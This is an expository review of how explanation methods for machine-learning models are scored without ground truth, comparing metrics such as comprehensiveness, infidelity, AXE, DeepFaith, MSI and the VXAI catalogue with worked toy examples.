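# Whether one evaluation framework can rank different explanation methods without ground truth

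## Explanation methods and the metrics that score them without ground truth

An explanation method is a procedure that explains why an AI model gave a particular output, or what some part of its internal computation does. People want such methods because the most capable models are neural networks with too many parameters for anyone to work out the reasons for an output by reading them. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods over the past decade, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items, from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

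Anyone who uses these methods therefore has to pick one. A US lender that turns down an application must send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons, which under the official interpretation of the rule must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). If one method ranks a short credit history first and another ranks high card balances first, the reasons the applicant receives depend on which method the lender uses. Similarly, a developer may want to know whether an image classifier recognises a husky by the animal or by the snow behind it. If the method highlights the wrong region, she will try to fix the wrong thing.

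A numerical score would make it easier to choose between explanation methods, as test-set accuracy does for classifiers. The question is whether one evaluation framework can score different kinds of explanation methods, and rank them fairly, when nobody knows the correct explanation.

### Forms of explanation

Most of the work on scoring concerns feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. For a refused loan it might assign 0.4 to missed payments and 0.1 to the applicant's income. The main families arrive at the numbers in different ways:

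- Gradient-based methods take the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, so the number expresses how fast the output moves when the feature moves a little. A well-known variant, Integrated Gradients, averages these derivatives along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.
- Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the fall in the output.
- LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) queries the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the answers. The fitted coefficients are the attribution.
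- Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. One adds the features in every possible order, notes how much the output changes as each feature enters, and averages over the orders.

Three of these families remove features, and because a model usually cannot run on an input with missing values, the removed features must be replaced. The replacement value, often called the baseline, may be zero, a population average, a draw from the training data or, for images, a blurred patch, and the choice changes the result. Sarpong and Commey point out that one can draw replacement values without regard to the remaining features or choose values that fit them, and that the two procedures agree only when the features are statistically independent. Features in a loan file are not independent, since income and credit limit tend to rise together.

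A rationale is a subset of the input marked as important, without scores. For example, it could be the two sentences in a film review that led a classifier to label the review negative. Any attribution can be turned into a rationale by keeping its highest-ranked features and discarding their scores.

Other explanations do not point at parts of the input. A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the output, such as "with $4,000 less debt, the model would have approved this loan". A concept explanation estimates how much an idea that people recognise, like snow, contributes to a classification. A free-text explanation is one or more sentences of ordinary prose about the reasons for an output. A description of an internal unit labels a component inside the network, for instance "this neuron responds to wheels". Sarpong and Commey treat counterfactuals, concepts and the study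 of internal mechanisms as lines of research separate from attribution. Most of the metrics defined below apply directly only to attributions and rationales.

### Why the correct explanation is usually missing

A person can check a classifier's label of "husky" by looking at the photograph, but has no such way to check the reason for the label. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) attributes this largely to the variety of users. The engineer of a self-driving car may want a detailed explanation for safety work, while the driver needs one short enough to absorb on the road, so no single set of correct explanations could serve both.

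That argument is about what people want from explanations, but a harder problem remains even for someone who only wants to know what the model did. Anyone with access to the network can list every multiplication in the computation, but the full list explains nothing to a human reader. Every shorter account leaves something out, and different accounts leave out different things. Sarpong and Commey accordingly call the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct "usually ill-posed", since each method satisfies its own set of mathematical axioms and preferring one attribution means preferring its axioms. Exceptions include very simple models and models built so that researchers know the answer in advance.

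Using human judgement in place of ground truth measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, rather than faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents what the model does. For example, people can mark the words in a text that justify a label, and researchers can then score an explanation by how well it matches those markings. A faithful explanation may score badly on such a test. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful explanation would point to the snow, and most people would reject it.

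In practice, too, the method that scores best on one property can score worst on the other. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which annotators had marked the supporting passages. They rated the importance of every word using gradients, LIME, and attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words. Attention agreed best with the human markings on five of the seven datasets, but on comprehensiveness, a metric meant to capture faithfulness, it scored below both gradients and LIME on all seven. For film reviews, the agreement score (the area under a precision-recall curve, at most 1) was 0.42 for attention and 0.28 for LIME, while comprehensiveness was 0.13 for attention and 0.19 for LIME.

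The pattern has exceptions. LIME led on both measures in two of the datasets, and on a set of short commonsense questions a random ordering of the words matched the annotators almost as well as attention did (0.59 against 0.61). The comparison also assumes that comprehensiveness measures faithfulness, which is part of the dispute. Still, few researchers would now accept human approval as the only standard. Yang and colleagues add an ethical objection, that explanations tuned to satisfy people may persuade them instead of informing them.

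### Metrics that need no reference answer

A reference-free metric scores an explanation without comparing it to a correct or human-written one. This is straightforward when the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree that imitates a neural network, because one can run both on the same inputs and count how often they differ. An attribution cannot be scored this way, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, because a list of importance numbers does not by itself predict anything. The usual remedy is to change the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and observe how the model's output changes.

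For an input x, let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of "refuse". Let R be a rationale, and let φ be an attribution that assigns the number φᵢ to feature i. Write x∖R for the input without the features in R, and x[R] for the input with only those features.

DeYoung and colleagues defined the two most widely used metrics for rationales:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

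sufficiency = s(x) − s(x[R])

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when the important features are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those features are kept, and lower is better, despite the name. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues first turn it into a rationale by taking its top k words, where k is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. They also report an average over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. In their version, a negative comprehensiveness is a warning, because the model became more confident after the supposedly important features were removed. Subhash and colleagues write both formulas with absolute values, so the same result would count in the explanation's favour.

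Deletion and insertion curves avoid having to choose a single k. Let Sₖ be the k highest-ranked features. A deletion curve plots s(x∖Sₖ) as k grows. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area under it is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input, restores features in order of rank and plots s(x[Sₖ]). For this curve, a larger area is better. A related metric, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the score drops s(x) − s(x∖Sₖ) from k = 0 up to some limit.

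The prediction gaps PGI and PGU use random noise in place of removal:

PGI = E |s(x) − s(x′)|, with noise added to the top k features

PGU = E |s(x) − s(x′)|, with noise added to all the other features

E is the average over many draws of the noise, and x′ is the noisy input. The gap on important features (PGI) should be large, and the gap on unimportant features (PGU) should be small. Both use the absolute value of the change.

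All the metrics so far use an attribution only for its ranking. Two others make use of the numbers themselves. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treats the attribution as a forecast. For a change I subtracted from the input, the attribution predicts a score drop of I·φ (each feature's change times its importance, summed), and the metric is the mean squared error of that prediction:

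infidelity = E [ (I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

Lower infidelity is better. The evaluator has to choose which changes I to average over, and Yeh and colleagues proved that this choice largely determines which attribution scores best. If the changes are vanishingly small and affect one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient. If each change removes one whole feature, it is occlusion, up to a rescaling by the input. A particular weighting over groups of features gives Shapley values.

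Faithfulness correlation draws many random subsets S of a fixed size and computes the correlation between the observed drop s(x) − s(x∖S) and the sum of the attributions in S. It is more lenient than infidelity because multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but can greatly change the infidelity.

Two further metrics do not measure faithfulness at all. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and Yeh and colleagues measure its opposite, the maximum sensitivity:

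maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within distance r of x

Lower is better. Comparisons between methods need care, because the numbers of one method may run to hundreds and those of another stay below 1, and Subhash and colleagues describe variants that use percentage changes for this reason. Complexity is how many features an explanation spreads its importance over. A common measure is entropy. Let pᵢ be the share of feature i in the total absolute importance; then

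entropy = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is zero when a single feature has all the attribution and reaches its maximum, ln d for d features, when all features have equal attribution. Neither formula includes the model's score, so an explanation that named the first feature of every input, whatever the model did, would get a perfect result on both. Yeh and colleagues themselves note that a constant explanation, which is vacuous, has optimal sensitivity.

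### A model with three features

A very small model is enough to show that these metrics can conflict. Let

s(x) = 0.1 + 0.6·max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2·x₃

and let the input be (1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement value. The score is 0.9. One can think of a loan approval in which x₁ is the applicant's salary, x₂ is a guarantor whose backing would do just as well, and x₃ is a clean payment record.

If the rationale is {1}, the salary, removing it leaves the score at 0.9 because the guarantor still supplies the full 0.6, so comprehensiveness is 0. The salary alone gives a score of 0.7, so sufficiency is 0.2. If the rationale is {3}, the payment record, removing it lowers the score to 0.7, so comprehensiveness is 0.2. The payment record alone gives a score of 0.3, so sufficiency is 0.6.

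{3} is the better rationale by comprehensiveness, and {1} is better by sufficiency. This disagreement is not a measurement error, since the calculation involves no noise, sampling or approximation. The two metrics measure different things that are both called "importance". The output does not depend on the salary while the guarantor is present, but the salary alone is enough to produce most of the score.

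A longer rationale hides this problem without resolving it. The set {1, 2} has comprehensiveness 0.6 and sufficiency 0.2, at least as good as {1} on both, and the whole input scores best, with 0.8 and 0. But an explanation that includes the whole input is useless, so a fair comparison has to fix the length or penalize complexity.

Attributions have the same problem. For this input, occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.2), because removing either the salary or the guarantor alone changes nothing. Shapley values are (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), because each of these two interchangeable features comes before the other in half of the orders and is then credited with the 0.6.

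| Metric | Better | Occlusion (0, 0, 0.2) | Shapley (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, features removed singly | lower | 0 | 0.06 |
| Infidelity, all three removed together | lower | 0.36 | 0 |
| Faithfulness correlation, subsets of one | higher | 1 | −1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, subsets of two | higher | −1 | 1 |
| Area under deletion curve | lower | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Area under insertion curve | higher | 0.57 | 0.63 |
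| Entropy | lower | 0 | 1.08 |

The two rows for faithfulness correlation use the same metric, model, input and attributions, and differ only in subset size. Increasing the subset size from one to two takes occlusion from a perfect score to the worst possible one, and Shapley values from the worst to a perfect one. Such complete reversals will be rare on real inputs, which have many more features, but a paper that reports faithfulness correlation without the subset size still omits a setting that can decide the result.

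Robustness metrics can penalise an explanation that is faithful to the model. At the nearby input (1.01, 1, 1) the gradient of the model is (0.6, 0, 0.2), since only the larger of the first two features counts, and at (1, 1.01, 1) it is (0, 0.6, 0.2). The model's score is the same at both points, and the gradient gives the model's slope exactly at each. Yet for a radius of 0.02 around the first point, the maximum sensitivity of the gradient is about 0.85, larger than the gradient itself. Subhash and colleagues note more generally that a faithful explanation of a model whose behaviour changes quickly may have to change quickly too.

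Rankings can reverse even when the model is simple. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature example in which adding a feature never lowers the score, yet infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different one of the same three attributions first. How often such reversals occur with trained models is an empirical question.

Researchers have responded to the problem in four ways. Some look for a single criterion that covers the existing methods, as Yeh and colleagues did when they offered infidelity as a "unifying framework" for attributions. Others doubt that one number can be enough and want a shared set of criteria. Yang and colleagues proposed an early version consisting of generalizability (how well the insight carries over to new cases), fidelity and persuasibility. Shanklin and colleagues hold that the choice of metric must be justified by the claim an explanation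 makes and how people use the explanation, so a loan notice and a debugging tool may properly call for different metrics. A fourth group would delay ranking methods until a metric has been shown to identify the right explanation on models where it is known.

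## The case for a single criterion

Researchers who want a single criterion argue that, without one, many explanation methods have been published with little evidence that they work. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of about 300 papers that introduced new explanation methods. One in three supported its method with anecdotes alone, and only one in seven ran a study with users. Image classification, by contrast, had ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs on which every team was scored the same way. Rawal and colleagues credit such benchmarks with much of AI's past progress.

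Quantus, an open-source library for scoring explanations, contains more than 35 metrics, according to *Explaining4.0*, the University of Potsdam's final report on the German research project that built the library. The report also warns that subtle changes to a metric's settings can make a chosen explanation method look better or worse than its rivals.

A single criterion with few settings would remove much of that freedom. One reason to think such a criterion exists is that the existing metrics are all meant to measure the same property, faithfulness. They also work in similar ways. A catalogue of metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, groups infidelity with several related metrics because they all compare an explanation with the model's response to changed inputs.

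### An early attempt with four metrics

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, took nine methods that mark the important parts of an image and applied them to ten image classifiers. They proposed four metrics, and on each of them lower is better:

- Bias is the gap between an attribution and the Shapley values, averaged over the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels.
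- The unexplained component is the shift in the network's internal representation when one masks the least important pixels, which together hold 5% of the total attribution. If the attribution is right, the shift should be small.
- Non-robustness is the change in the attributions of one half of the image when one covers the other half.
- Mutual verification is the distance between the attributions that two methods produce for the same image.

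Exact Shapley values take far too long to compute for every pixel of an image, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them by sampling. Any single estimate is noisy, but the bias metric uses only the average over a large set of pixels, where most of the noise cancels.

The four metrics ranked the methods differently. LIME had the smallest unexplained component on nine of the ten networks and the worst robustness on all ten. LIME divides an image into patches before scoring them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor robustness to the fact that covering half of the image changes the patches. LIME's rank also varied within a single metric. On LeNet, a small network, it had the lowest bias of seven methods over the top 10% of pixels and the highest over the top 90%. Not every metric applied to every method. Grad-CAM, for example, assigns importance to the network's internal features instead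 of to pixels, so Zhang and colleagues left it out of the comparison of unexplained components.

One objection is that the bias metric favours methods based on Shapley values, since it uses Shapley values as the standard. Zhang and colleagues reply that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, had lower bias than DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values. This answers only part of the objection, because DeepSHAP may have had higher bias only because it approximates Shapley values badly. A method that computed them exactly would have no bias apart from sampling error, whatever the model. Using the metric therefore means assuming that Shapley values are the correct attributions.

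### Alignment between model and explanation

Later proposals try to reduce evaluation to one number. The most ambitious is Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF). Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* to replace separate, task-specific evaluations. They describe current practice as fragmented, hard to calibrate and lacking a unifying theory.

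GEF disturbs the function that a model computes, which may also change the explanation of that model. The score measures how closely the two changes align. If the explanation represents the model faithfully, it should change a lot when the model's behaviour changes a lot and stay the same when the behaviour does. Unlike a test of whether the top five features are the right ones, this criterion needs no threshold between important and unimportant features, which removes one setting that an evaluator could adjust to favour a preferred method.

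Hedström and colleagues use differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, because equal disturbances do not have equal effects in a neural network. For example, the last step of a typical classifier turns an internal score into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Raising the score from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 5 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998. An evaluator who counted both as disturbances of size 1 would expect the explanation to change equally in both cases, and would mark down a faithful explanation that changed much less in the second. Differential geometry can measure distance in a way that accounts for how much a function stretches or compresses each region. According to the University of Potsdam, this corrects for two simplifying assumptions in earlier metrics, that the model is roughly linear and that a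 disturbance has a constant effect. The correction matters most for deep networks, where the curvature is greatest. A faster version, Fast-GEF, makes the calculation practical on larger problems.

The criterion has a wide range. Hedström and colleagues ran benchmarks on text, images and tabular data, and compared four kinds of explanation that researchers rarely put side by side:

- local linear approximators, the family to which LIME belongs
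- feature visualisation, which produces an image that strongly activates some part of the network
- large language models that explain another model's output after the fact
- sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of them active at a time.

Metrics that delete the top-ranked features cannot score a synthetic image or a paragraph of prose, because neither ranks the features of an input. GEF can score both, because it only needs a measure of how far apart two explanations are. This is an advance on the work of 2019, in which even two kinds of heatmap could not always be compared with the same metric. However, using the same metric does not make the comparison fair. LIME explains one prediction and feature visualisation describes a component of the network, so a higher score for one of them may reflect the difference in task.

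An evaluator's choices could re-enter through the measure of distance. In *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, Kumar (2026) expresses the general point in a formula that defines a faithfulness measure only once someone has chosen a distance and a surrogate, a rule that turns the explanation into predictions. Hedström and colleagues offer a partial answer: the relevant geometry is the one the model has learned, not one the evaluator imposes. That is convincing for the model's side of the comparison. For a written explanation, someone still has to decide how to represent sentences as numbers, and one representation may put "income was too low" close to "debt was too high" while another puts them far apart.

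A more basic difficulty for any criterion of this kind is that a faithful explanation should have alignment, but an unfaithful one can have it too. Suppose someone reverses the sign of every number in a faithful attribution. The reversed attribution is wrong about every feature, but whenever the model changes, the reversed attribution changes by exactly as much as the original. Comparing the sizes of the two distortions would therefore give both attributions the same score.

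### Recovering the model's output from real data

Rawal and colleagues set themselves a narrower task. Their framework, AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), covers attributions for single predictions on tabular data, where the model gives a yes-or-no output. They derive it from three principles that in their view any evaluation of such attributions should satisfy:

- Local contextualization: when the input changes, the metric should not always prefer that the explanation stay the same.
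- Model relativism: when the model changes, the metric should not always prefer that the explanation stay the same.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. ("Manifold" here means the region in which real data lie.)

Local contextualization and model relativism are arguments against metrics that compare an explanation with a fixed reference. Some benchmarks use a linear model and treat its coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction. Rawal and colleagues take a model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 and show that the usual comparisons depend only on the order and sign of the coefficients. Every score stays the same if the coefficients are changed to 0.99 and 0.01, where the second feature hardly matters, or to 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as the first.

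On-manifold evaluation rules out the prediction gaps PGI and PGU, because they add noise to features and so create inputs that may resemble no real case. Rawal and colleagues also argue that such sensitivity-based metrics are not an independent check on LIME and SHAP (a tool for estimating Shapley values), which themselves compute attributions by querying the model on synthetic inputs. In their view, these metrics merely encode a preference for one type of sensitivity analysis. The result of Yeh and colleagues supports this argument, since it shows that how the inputs are changed largely determines which attribution has the best infidelity.

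AXE avoids synthetic inputs altogether. The evaluator supplies a dataset of real cases, the model's output on each of them, the attribution to be scored and a number n. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Take the n features that the attribution ranks as most important.
2. Using only those features and the other cases in the dataset, try to recover the model's output for the case in question.
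3. Score the explanation between 0 and 1 by how accurately this succeeds, and average over all cases.

One way to recover the decision is to take a vote among nearest neighbours. If an attribution gives missed payments as the main reason for a refusal, an evaluator finds the five other applicants with the closest number of missed payments and checks what the model decided for them. If it refused most of them, missed payments alone were enough to recover the decision.

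Rawal and colleagues test the framework on fairwashing, the use of an explanation to certify that a model ignores a protected attribute, such as race, that in fact determines its output. For example, a lender could build a model that decides by race for real applicants but switches to a harmless feature whenever an input looks artificial. Since LIME bases its attribution on artificial inputs, it ranks the harmless feature as the most important. A metric that perturbs the input may then score this false explanation highly, because the perturbed inputs also look artificial. AXE tests whether the harmless feature can predict the model's decisions on real applicants, which it usually cannot. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE defeats a state-of-the-art attack on explanations, which is strong evidence for the on-manifold principle, at least where someone has tampered with the model.

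The same design creates a weakness in ordinary cases, because a feature can predict the model's output without influencing it. Suppose a model approves loans by income alone, but a cutoff on credit limit would reproduce about 95% of its decisions on real applicants. AXE would give a high score to an explanation that names only the credit limit, even though changing an applicant's credit limit would never change the decision. PGI for this explanation would be exactly zero, so in this case the metric that Rawal and colleagues reject is the better measure.

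The case for AXE is that a good explanation helps people predict what the model will do, a view based on user studies. By that standard, the credit limit is informative. This aim is defensible and close to what researchers call simulatability, but it differs from identifying the features the model uses. An auditor who wants to forecast decisions and an applicant who wants to know what to change would need different answers, and AXE gives the one the auditor needs.

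Within the tabular setting, the evaluator still has to choose n, the reference dataset and the procedure for recovering the output. If that procedure is a vote among neighbours, the evaluator must also choose the number of neighbours and how to measure the distance between cases. In a dataset with few refused applicants near the case in question, using five neighbours could easily give the opposite result from using fifty.

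Another limit is that AXE can ignore the sign of an attribution. Its score depends on which features are at the top of the list, so if one ranks features by the size of their importance alone, two attributions that list the same features with different signs will get the same score. Rawal and colleagues open their paper with several explanations of a neural network's positive prediction of diabetes. SHAP gives the patient's body mass index negative importance, as a reason against the prediction, while Integrated Gradients gives it positive importance.

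### One explanation that is best on ten metrics

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, keep the perturbation metrics and try to show that they need not conflict. They rewrite ten faithfulness metrics in a common notation and argue that a single explanation can be optimal on all of them. If this holds, the metrics share a target that could serve in place of ground truth.

Four of the ten use the numbers in an attribution: faithfulness correlation, infidelity, and two relatives called faithfulness estimate and monotonicity correlation. In the notation used so far, choose subsets of features S₁, S₂ and so on up to S_N. For each subset there is an effect that the attribution predicts and an effect that one observes:

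predicted effect of removing Sᵢ = sum of φⱼ over the features j in Sᵢ

observed effect of removing Sᵢ = Δ(s(x), s(x∖Sᵢ))

score = τ(predicted effects, observed effects)

Here Δ is a measure of the change in the output, such as the absolute difference, and τ is a correlation. The four metrics differ mainly in the subsets they use. For example, this version of faithfulness correlation uses every possible subset, while infidelity draws subsets at random.

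The other six use only the order of the features. They include the deletion and insertion curves and their variants, which remove features in ascending or descending order, stop early, or average over many inputs.

Guo and colleagues suppose that some attribution φ* has the highest possible correlation for every input and every collection of subsets. Such an attribution is optimal on the first four metrics almost by definition, and they prove that it is also optimal on the other six. Suppose that, for some subsets A and B, φ* predicts at least as large an effect for A as for B, but removing B has the larger effect. Some other attribution would order this pair correctly and have a higher correlation on it, which contradicts the assumption. φ* must therefore order all subsets correctly. The k features with the highest values of φ* have the largest sum of any k features, so removing them must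 have the largest effect. Since this is true for every k, removing features in this order gives the best possible curve.

The proof is sound given its premise, but the premise is very strong. It fails for the three-feature loan model of the previous section, in which the salary (feature 1) and the guarantor (feature 2) were interchangeable and a clean payment record (feature 3) added a smaller amount:

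- Removing the payment record lowers the score by 0.2, and removing the guarantor alone lowers it by 0. So φ₃ must be larger than φ₂.
- Removing the salary and the guarantor together lowers the score by 0.6, and removing the salary and the payment record lowers it by 0.2. So φ₁ + φ₂ must be larger than φ₁ + φ₃, which means that φ₂ must be larger than φ₃.

No attribution can satisfy both requirements, because no ordering of the features is best at both lengths. The payment record is the most damaging single feature, but the most damaging pair does not include it. The earlier reversal of faithfulness correlation between subsets of one and two features was an instance of the same conflict.

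Features with opposing effects are another obstacle. Guo and colleagues define both the attributions and the observed effects as numbers between 0 and 1. In a linear model where a high income raises the score by 0.3 and a past default lowers it by 0.3, removing either feature changes the output by 0.3, but removing both leaves it unchanged because the effects cancel. Since attributions cannot be negative, the predicted effect of removing both features can never be smaller than that of removing one, so the required attribution does not exist here either. It does exist where all effects point in the same direction and add up, but the common metrics would hardly conflict in such a model.

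The proposition in the 2025 paper assumes that φ* exists. In the slides for the conference version, *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2026) say they have proved that φ* exists in theory and is optimal on all ten metrics. The two small models above show that no such proof can hold for models in general under the 2025 paper's definitions.

The metrics need not agree perfectly for one explainer to do well on all of them together, and this weaker claim may be enough in practice. Guo and colleagues call φ* analytically intractable, so they train a neural network to approximate it. The network learns from existing explanations, after they remove near-duplicates and filter the rest using the ten metrics. Training also directly rewards a high correlation between predicted and observed effects. On 12 tasks with images, text and tables, covering six models and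 six datasets, the network ranked best overall across the ten metrics. But this result is weaker evidence of faithfulness because the metrics were also used in training.

When Guo and colleagues put the metrics in a common form, they also change infidelity from a squared error into a correlation. They describe the result as a discretized version of the original, but it loses the sensitivity to scale that distinguished infidelity from faithfulness correlation.

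Shanklin and colleagues also write a broad class of faithfulness metrics in a single form, but they draw the opposite conclusion. In their scheme, a metric consists of the comparisons it makes between inputs, an assessment of the explanation on each comparison, and a rule for aggregating the assessments. They use this form to show where metrics differ, and then ask what could justify one choice over another. Guo and colleagues leave that question to the user, who selects τ, Δ and the way of removing features (noise, a fixed replacement value or interpolation). Which explanation is optimal depends on those selections, so a different replacement value can produce a different optimum.

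DeepFaith accepts attributions over image patches, words or table columns. It also accepts rankings without scores, which it converts into evenly spaced scores. It does not accept counterfactuals or prose explanations.

### A score for small and sufficient heatmaps

In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) build the trade-off between completeness and brevity into the score. They work with image classifiers and heatmaps, which display attributions as brightness over the image. They identify two failures of insertion and deletion curves. First, a heatmap that covers the relevant object and much else can score about as well as one that covers only the object. Second, when an image contains two regions that are each enough for a correct prediction, a heatmap that marks only one gets a poor deletion score because the model can still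 rely on the other.

Their metric is called Minimality-Sufficiency Integration, or MSI. It takes a heatmap with values between 0 and 1 and a threshold α, and it treats the pixels above α as relevant. Three quantities enter the calculation:

separation = accuracy with only the relevant pixels − accuracy with only the other pixels

curve difference = average accuracy when keeping the brightest pixels − average accuracy when deleting them

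MSI = ½ (separation + curve difference) − share of the image marked as relevant

The averages cover all cut-offs from α to 1. The deletion part first removes everything below α, so that a second sufficient region outside the heatmap cannot sustain the prediction.

In a simple example of how the formula works, each image has two regions, each covering 10% of the picture. The model is always right when either region is visible and always wrong when both are hidden. Each heatmap gives the value 1 to the pixels it marks and 0 to the rest.

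| What the heatmap marks | Separation | Curve difference | Share of image | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both regions | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The whole image | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The heatmap that marks both regions ranks first, the heatmap that marks only one gets partial credit, and the heatmap that marks everything gets none. This order is sensible, and unlike comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the criterion does not reward an explanation for including everything.

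The ranking depends on how much weight the formula gives to brevity. MSI subtracts the marked share of the image at full weight, so marking an extra tenth of the image lowers the score as much as a fall of 0.1 in the average of the other two terms. The idea of faithfulness does not determine that weight. A classifier that separates foggy from clear photographs may well use the entire image, and a heatmap that accurately showed this would lose nearly a full point. Singh and colleagues justify the penalty by the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory that a good representation keeps what is needed to predict the output and as little else as possible. They also report that MSI agrees better with human intuition than existing metrics do. That is a reason to call the explanations that score well on MSI concise or plausible, but it does not show that they are more faithful.

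The threshold α is another free choice. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the score is sensitive to it, and they recommend trying a range of values for each model and dataset and keeping the one that gives the highest MSI. Because α applies to the heatmap's values, two heatmaps with the same pixel ranking can get different scores. For example, squaring all the values preserves the ranking but moves every pixel between 0.50 and 0.71 below a threshold of 0.5. A comparison between methods therefore depends partly on how each method scales its output.

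MSI also relies on images with most of their pixels missing, which are unlike anything in the training data. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* raises this objection to insertion and deletion scores in general, because the model's response to an unnatural image may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Singh and colleagues discuss the problem and reject the remedies that retrain or fine-tune the model on masked images, arguing that these change the model one wants to explain. Their argument does not apply to the alternative in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, which leaves the model unchanged and uses an image generator to fill the masked regions with realistic content. However, this alternative requires the evaluator to choose a generator as well.

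Singh and colleagues claim less for their score, MSI, than Hedström and colleagues claim for GEF. MSI ranks heatmaps for image classifiers, and they concede that what counts as a good explanation depends on the application, such as debugging, auditing or supporting human decisions.

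## The case for a shared set of criteria

Singh and colleagues had to choose how much weight to give brevity in MSI. Many researchers would rather not combine such different qualities into one number. They think an explanation can be good or bad in several ways, so a framework should standardise the list of criteria and report a score on each, much as a car test reports fuel use and crash safety separately.

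The main argument for a shared set of criteria is that a useless explanation can satisfy almost any single criterion. A heatmap that covers the whole image leaves out nothing relevant, and a method that names the same concept for every input is perfectly robust. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that each of these fails on some other criterion, so a full set would expose it.

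### From three properties to twelve

Yang and colleagues define a high-quality explanation as one that scores high on all three criteria in their early list: generalizability, fidelity and persuasibility. Persuasibility depends on the audience, so they would compare it only between explanations shown to the same kind of users for the same task. Their definition does not settle which explanation is better when one is more faithful and the other more persuasive.

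Later lists grew longer. Nauta and colleagues published the Co-12 properties in 2023, in three groups:

- Content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity (whether the explanation is specific to this case) and covariate complexity (how complicated the features in it are).
- Presentation: compactness, composition and confidence.
- User: context, coherence with what the user already knows, and controllability, meaning how far the user can interact with the explanation.

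Software cannot measure all of these without human participants. The Quantus library is limited to feature attributions and to metrics that a program can compute, which it groups into six categories. Faithfulness, robustness and complexity are qualities of an explanation. The other three are kinds of test. Localization tests check whether the attribution falls on the region people expect, randomization tests check whether scrambling the model's parameters changes it, and axiomatic tests check whether it has certain formal properties. A method's Quantus profile therefore mixes qualities with test procedures.

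### The VXAI catalogue

VXAI (the evaluation of explainable AI) is a much larger attempt that covers all types of explanation and all metrics that don't require experiments with people. DFKI, where Dembinsky and colleagues work, also publishes it as an online catalogue.

In January 2025, Dembinsky and colleagues searched three databases by keyword and found 673 distinct papers, only 6 of which entered the final collection. A low yield was predictable, because researchers usually introduce a metric in a paper about a new explanation method and have no common vocabulary for metrics. They used the search mainly to find surveys, then added 317 papers from the surveys' references and 39 from a manual search. Each of the 362 papers proposes a metric or a new variant of one. The newest date from 2024, so the collection lacks the recent single scores (GEF, AXE, DeepFaith and MSI).

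The papers contain more than 400 metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues merged those that work in similar ways into 41 groups. One group, drawn from 75 papers, contains the metrics that remove or keep features according to the explanation's ranking, such as comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves. Eight groups each come from a single paper.

They then classified every group along three axes. The first is the type of explanation: feature attributions, concepts, examples (which include counterfactuals), surrogates (readable models that imitate the original) and free text. The second, contextuality, is how much a metric has to intervene. Thirteen groups need only the explanation and the input, 13 also observe the model, 7 change the input, 6 change the model itself, and 2 require data or models that come with a reference explanation. The third is the list of criteria, which Dembinsky and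 colleagues call desiderata.

| Criterion | Name in VXAI | Requirement | Metric groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Fidelity | The explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning | 18 |
| Plausibility | Plausibility | It fits what people expect | 12 |
| Robustness | Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations | 6 |
| Low complexity | Parsimony | It is concise | 5 |
| Repeatability | Consistency | The same case gets the same explanation every time | 2 |
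| Coverage | Coverage | Every case gets an explanation | 2 |
| Efficiency | Efficiency | It is quick to compute and widely usable | 1 |

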